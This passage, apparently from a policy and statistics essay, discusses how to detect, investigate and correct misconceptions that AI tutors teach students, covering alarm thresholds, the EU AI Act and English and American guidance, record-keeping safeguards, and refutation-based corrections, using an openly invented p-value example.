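Each false alarm takes time from people who could be investigating a real one. It may also lead a company to rewrite a good explanation, or a teacher to spend a lesson correcting a belief the tutor never spread. After enough false alarms, people stop reading any of the alarms.

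But a strict threshold misses real errors. If the true shares are 40% and 30%, a monitor comparing 400 exposed students with 4,000 unexposed students has only a little over a 50% chance of getting a p-value below 0.0001, so the alarm in the example was partly luck.

It may be better to test each belief at the ordinary 5% threshold, then retest any that cross it with different students. The table compares this with one strict test, for 500 beliefs and the group sizes above.

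| | One strict test | Two ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms if the tutor had no effect | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| Chance of catching the p-value error, perfect question | About 55% | About 95% |
| Chance of catching it, imperfect question | About 15% | About 65% |
| Answers needed | 2.2 million | About 2.3 million |

The second round requires little testing because only about 25 beliefs would reach it by chance, plus any that the tutor really affected. One extra false alarm a year seems acceptable in exchange for catching many more of the real errors. If an error could hurt someone, such as a wrong drug dose taught to nursing students, I would read the logs without waiting for the second test.

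### Investigating an alarm

An alarm means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the tutor may not have caused it. Repeating the test won't settle this if confused students are more likely to hear the error, because they will also be overrepresented among those who heard it in the second sample.

The quickest check is to read the question and a few dozen of the logged conversations. The question may have two defensible answers, or the tutor may have given the wrong definition and corrected it two lines later. Next, the investigators can check the negative controls for signs of earlier confusion.

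The best check is a test from before the exposure, which in the invented course cut the gap from ten points to four. With 4,000 equally confused students as the comparison group, a four-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.11. The investigators couldn't rule out that the tutor had no effect, and would need more exposed students to find out. They could fix the tutor without waiting for the answer, because the definition is wrong whether or not anyone believed it.

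## Who must monitor, and how misled learners can be corrected

Monitoring costs money, and a company that looks for its tutor's errors may have to admit to them, so some companies will monitor only if the law requires it. The European Union has a law that covers some educational AI, while England's education department and the American medical colleges have issued guidance. Neither the law nor the guidance requires anyone to check what learners believe months after they use a tutor.

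### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In education, these are systems used to decide who gets into a school or course, evaluate learning outcomes, judge what level of education suits a student, or detect cheating in tests. An AI tutor arguably evaluates learning outcomes, since it has to judge a student's answer before responding.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would nevertheless leave ordinary tutors outside the high-risk class. The draft limits the class to evaluations that count towards a grade or qualification, which excludes tutors that only give feedback. It also excludes apps that students choose to use on their own, unless they lead to a recognized certificate. But a learning assistant becomes high-risk if it produces graded reports that teachers use to decide students'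 final grades. If two tutors taught the same false definition of a p-value, only the one that contributes to grades would have to meet the high-risk rules.

The Act's wording seems broader, because it covers the evaluation of learning outcomes even when those outcomes are "used to steer the learning process" (quoted in Media and Learning, 2026). A tutor that notices a student struggling with fractions and assigns more of them seems to fit that description. The consultation on the draft ran until July 23, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026, so the exclusion of tutors could still change.

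Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. Providers could include delayed tests of learners' beliefs, but the rule doesn't require them.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives them at most 15 days, ten if someone has died, and two for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The period starts when the provider or the organization using the system becomes aware of the incident, so a provider could still report an error that came to light after six months.

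The bigger obstacle is the definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Education is a fundamental right, but the draft would count a breach only if it significantly interferes with such rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, but none involves false beliefs.

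A false belief could still lead to a reportable incident. The draft includes indirect harm, such as a doctor making a wrong diagnosis because an AI system misread a scan. If a high-risk tutor taught a nursing student the wrong dose of a drug and a patient later died, the same reasoning might apply. But the report would come too late for the patient, and only if someone connected the death with a conversation from perhaps a year earlier.

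These duties have no practical effect on educational systems yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for such systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It isn't clear whether replacing a tutor's underlying model would count as a significant change. The guidance on monitoring plans that the European Commission must publish by September 2, 2027 would be a good place to recommend delayed tests.

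### England's safety standards

England's guidance covers ordinary AI tutors. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) describes what suppliers of AI products for schools and colleges should do, and the department expanded it in January 2026.

It sets no maximum error rate. Suppliers should test new versions before release, make sure the product consistently works as intended, and support their claims with evidence. Products should also not flatter or mislead users, or express unjustified confidence. These expectations matter for reinforced misconceptions because a tutor that flatters a student may confirm the student's mistake.

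The guidance has much more detail on students who let AI do their thinking. A tutor should start with hints, ask the student to attempt a step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often students try to hand over the work. These measures could reduce the number of students who never learn the material, but a student who genuinely attempts every step can still learn a false definition.

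The department also expects experts to monitor how AI affects learners' development, and suppliers to publish a child-development impact plan with outcome measures and review dates. A supplier could easily add a six-month test for misconceptions to that plan. The supplier would have a record of what the tutor told each learner, because the product must already log prompts and responses.

In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) suspected that many tools in schools did not yet meet the updated standards. The government is also testing educational technology in real classrooms, and a minister said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026) that these trials would evaluate the effect on learner outcomes. To detect more than changes in test scores, the trials will need to include questions about particular false beliefs.

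### Guidance for American medical schools

The AAMC, which represents American medical colleges, advises against relying on a single assessment of an AI tool. It recommends that schools decide before introducing a tool what counts as success and who will review the data. Committees that include students as well as doctors, teachers, AI developers and ethicists should review the data monthly at first and then quarterly. Tools that affect clinical education need more formal checks, with performance thresholds and a procedure for raising concerns.

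The recommended measures include accuracy and the tool's effect on clinical reasoning, which could both help detect a false belief. Much of the other evidence would come from surveys, observation and user feedback, which are less likely to reveal an error that students believe. The AAMC doesn't ask medical schools to test students again months later, but they are well placed to do so because they teach and examine the same students for years.

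### Keeping records of what children believe

To find a delayed harm, someone has to connect what a tutor told a student in October with what the student believed in March, which in schools means keeping records of what children believe.

There are good reasons to object to keeping records of students' misconceptions. A school could use them to put a child in a lower class, or a company could use them to sell extra lessons. Students who know someone is recording their mistakes may stop asking naive questions, which are often the most useful to ask a tutor. The records would also contain errors, because tests wrongly flag some students.

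Some of these risks are avoidable, because telling students about an error requires only an exposure record, which shows that a student received a false statement. It does not require a belief record, which shows how the student answered a later question.

*Sampling* can therefore limit the number of belief records collected. In the invented statistics course, the university needed only 4,400 of the 20,000 students to answer the p-value question, so most students would have no belief record for it. But the university would still need exposure records for all 1,000 students who heard the error if it wanted to contact them.

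*Short retention* is harder to arrange. A school can delete the link between names and test answers after the last planned test. But if it deletes the conversations in January and someone discovers in May that the tutor made an error, it can't find out which students heard it. Keeping only the errors that reviewers have already spotted doesn't solve this. A reasonable compromise would be to delete students' messages early and keep the tutor's explanations longer, after removing any personal details the tutor repeated.

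*Consent* would let families refuse the delayed tests, but those who refuse may differ from the rest, which would make the results less representative. A student who opts out of the tests should still receive corrections. In England, consent may not be the legal basis for this kind of work. The Department for Education says the data regulator considers "legitimate interest" the likely basis for children's generative AI products, but schools could still offer families a choice.

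The EU's 2026 regulation is a possible model for the safeguards. It lets companies use sensitive personal data to detect bias in AI systems, but only if other data, including anonymous data, would not be enough. They must limit re-use, protect identities (for example, by replacing names with codes), control and document access, and delete the data when the work is done. The permission doesn't cover research on misconceptions, but the same safeguards would suit that research. The regulation's ban on sharing the data would need an exception so that someone could match the conversations with the test results.

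### Who should hold the records

| Holder | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Already has the conversations and can correct the tutor quickly | Has a product to defend and could use the records commercially |
| School | Knows the students and can teach the topic again | Often has too few exposed students to detect an effect, and could misuse the records in grading |
| Independent body | Can combine results from many schools and compare rival tutors | Needs funding, and would create a large store of children's data for someone to steal |

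Dividing the records seems safer than giving them all to one holder. The developer could keep the exposure records, and the school could keep the names and test answers, which the developer would not need to see. An independent body would receive coded versions of both sets of records, without names, and compare the answers of exposed and unexposed students. If it found a harmful error, it would send the relevant codes to the school, which could look up the names.

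Codes don't guarantee anonymity, because in a small class the date and topic of a conversation may be enough to identify a student. Once someone has found an error, each school could share less by matching its own records and reporting only how many exposed and unexposed students held the belief and how many in each group did not. An analyst could combine those four numbers across schools without seeing any student's answers.

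### Correcting the tutor and contacting learners

Once investigators confirm a seeded misconception, the developer should save the faulty version and its logs before correcting the tutor. For high-risk systems, Article 73 already bars providers from altering the system during an investigation in ways that could obscure the cause, unless they tell the authorities first. A saved version also lets researchers check which questions produced the error.

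One correct reply doesn't show that the correction worked, because the tutor's answers vary. If the tutor still gave the wrong definition in 5% of replies, there would be only about a 5% chance that 60 independent test replies were all correct, so 60 correct replies would be good evidence that the error rate had fallen below 5%. The test should include leading questions such as "so p is the chance that the null hypothesis is true, right?", and the developer should repeat it after every update.

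The next step is to search the logs for everyone who received the error, even if it was worded differently. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but doesn't require them to tell the people affected. A school or company can still do so. The notice should identify the false statement, explain the correct idea and include a question to try. The tutor could also show the notice to anyone whose conversation history contains the error, without giving the school their names.

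Teachers need the explanation too, since some may hold the same misconception. They don't necessarily need to know which students heard the error. A notice that "some students in this course received a wrong definition of a p-value" is enough for a teacher to plan a lesson.

### What the correction should contain

A *refutation text* states the misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct idea. For the p-value error, it could read:

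> A p-value of 0.03 means that if the drug did nothing, a difference at least as large as the one in the trial would occur 3% of the time. You may have learned that it means there is a 3% chance that the drug does nothing, which is wrong. To estimate that chance, you would also need to know how plausible it was before the trial that the drug worked.

The three sentences after "This is wrong" give students another way to make sense of the number. In the warehouse experiments, a denial worked much better when it came with another explanation.

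Corbett and Tangen's trial of psychology myths is the best guide to the size of the effect over months. Two months after people read a textbook-style passage, their belief in the myths was still 12 points lower than the control group's on a 100-point scale. The trial tested popular myths, so a refutation text might work better or worse against a false definition that a student has used in dozens of exercises.

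Since corrections can fade within weeks, students will probably need to do more than read them once. In *spaced retrieval practice*, they answer questions from memory at intervals and check their answers each time. A student could answer the drug question the day after the correction, the coin question a week later, and new questions after one month and three. Recalling the correct definition should make it easier to remember, and checking the answer gives students another chance to notice the error.

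The reminders in the fact-checking experiments support the general idea, but they didn't require people to recall an explanation. The size of the benefit for correcting a tutor's errors is unknown.

### Could a correction spread the error?

In the invented course, 6,100 students hold the false belief, and 5,700 of them never heard it from the tutor, so correcting only the exposed students would miss most of those who need help. But a correction sent to the whole course would also repeat the error to 13,900 students who don't believe it, and some might later remember the false definition but forget that it was wrong.

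Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested this worry in three experiments with 1,718 people. The first used six true and six false claims that few people knew, such as the true claim that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Some participants saw the claims alone, some saw them only in fact-checks, some saw both and some saw neither. A week later, they answered questions that required reasoning from the claims, then rated how much they believed each one.

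The researchers deliberately made the corrections weak. Each one repeated the claim and marked it "FALSE" without explaining why, since an explanation would have made the correction easier to remember. They waited a week so that people would forget details while the claim still felt familiar. If repeating an error in order to correct it spreads the error, the effect should have appeared under these conditions.

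The results varied somewhat, but overall there was substantial evidence that people who first encountered a false claim in a correction did not end up with stronger misconceptions than people who had never seen it. The combined result is more convincing than the first experiment alone, which was a little too small, with 371 people in the final analysis.

Other studies suggest that repeating the error in a correction can help. Ecker and colleagues describe a flu vaccine experiment in which a leaflet that set myths beside facts reduced misconceptions more than one with only facts. They suggest that seeing the error and the correction together helps people notice the conflict and revise what they know. This may also explain why a multiple-choice test can teach errors when a correction that repeats them doesn't, since the test doesn't mark the wrong options as false.

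These results suggest that sending a correction to the whole course would be reasonably safe, but they may not fully apply here, because a false definition of a p-value is more tempting than an obscure fact about Scotland and a semester is longer than a week. The university could first give the correction to a few randomly chosen classes and check that it doesn't make the false belief more common. If the tutor had invented an unusual rule and only 50 students had heard it, there would be little reason to send the correction to the other 19,950.

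### Testing learners again

A student who answers correctly after reading the correction may still forget it, so the university should test both exposed and unexposed students again after several months, using a question they haven't practiced. If it is unsure how many practice questions to give, it can correct everyone and randomly vary how many each student gets afterward.

The tutor's effect is gone when both groups hold the false belief at the same rate, even if that rate is still 30%. The university has then repaired the damage from the tutor, but it still has to address the remaining false beliefs through ordinary teaching.

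The university will find it hard to show that the effect has gone completely. Suppose it tests all 1,000 exposed students and 4,000 comparable unexposed students, and finds that exactly 30% of each group hold the false belief. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about plus or minus three percentage points, so about 30 of the exposed students could still hold the belief because of the tutor's error.
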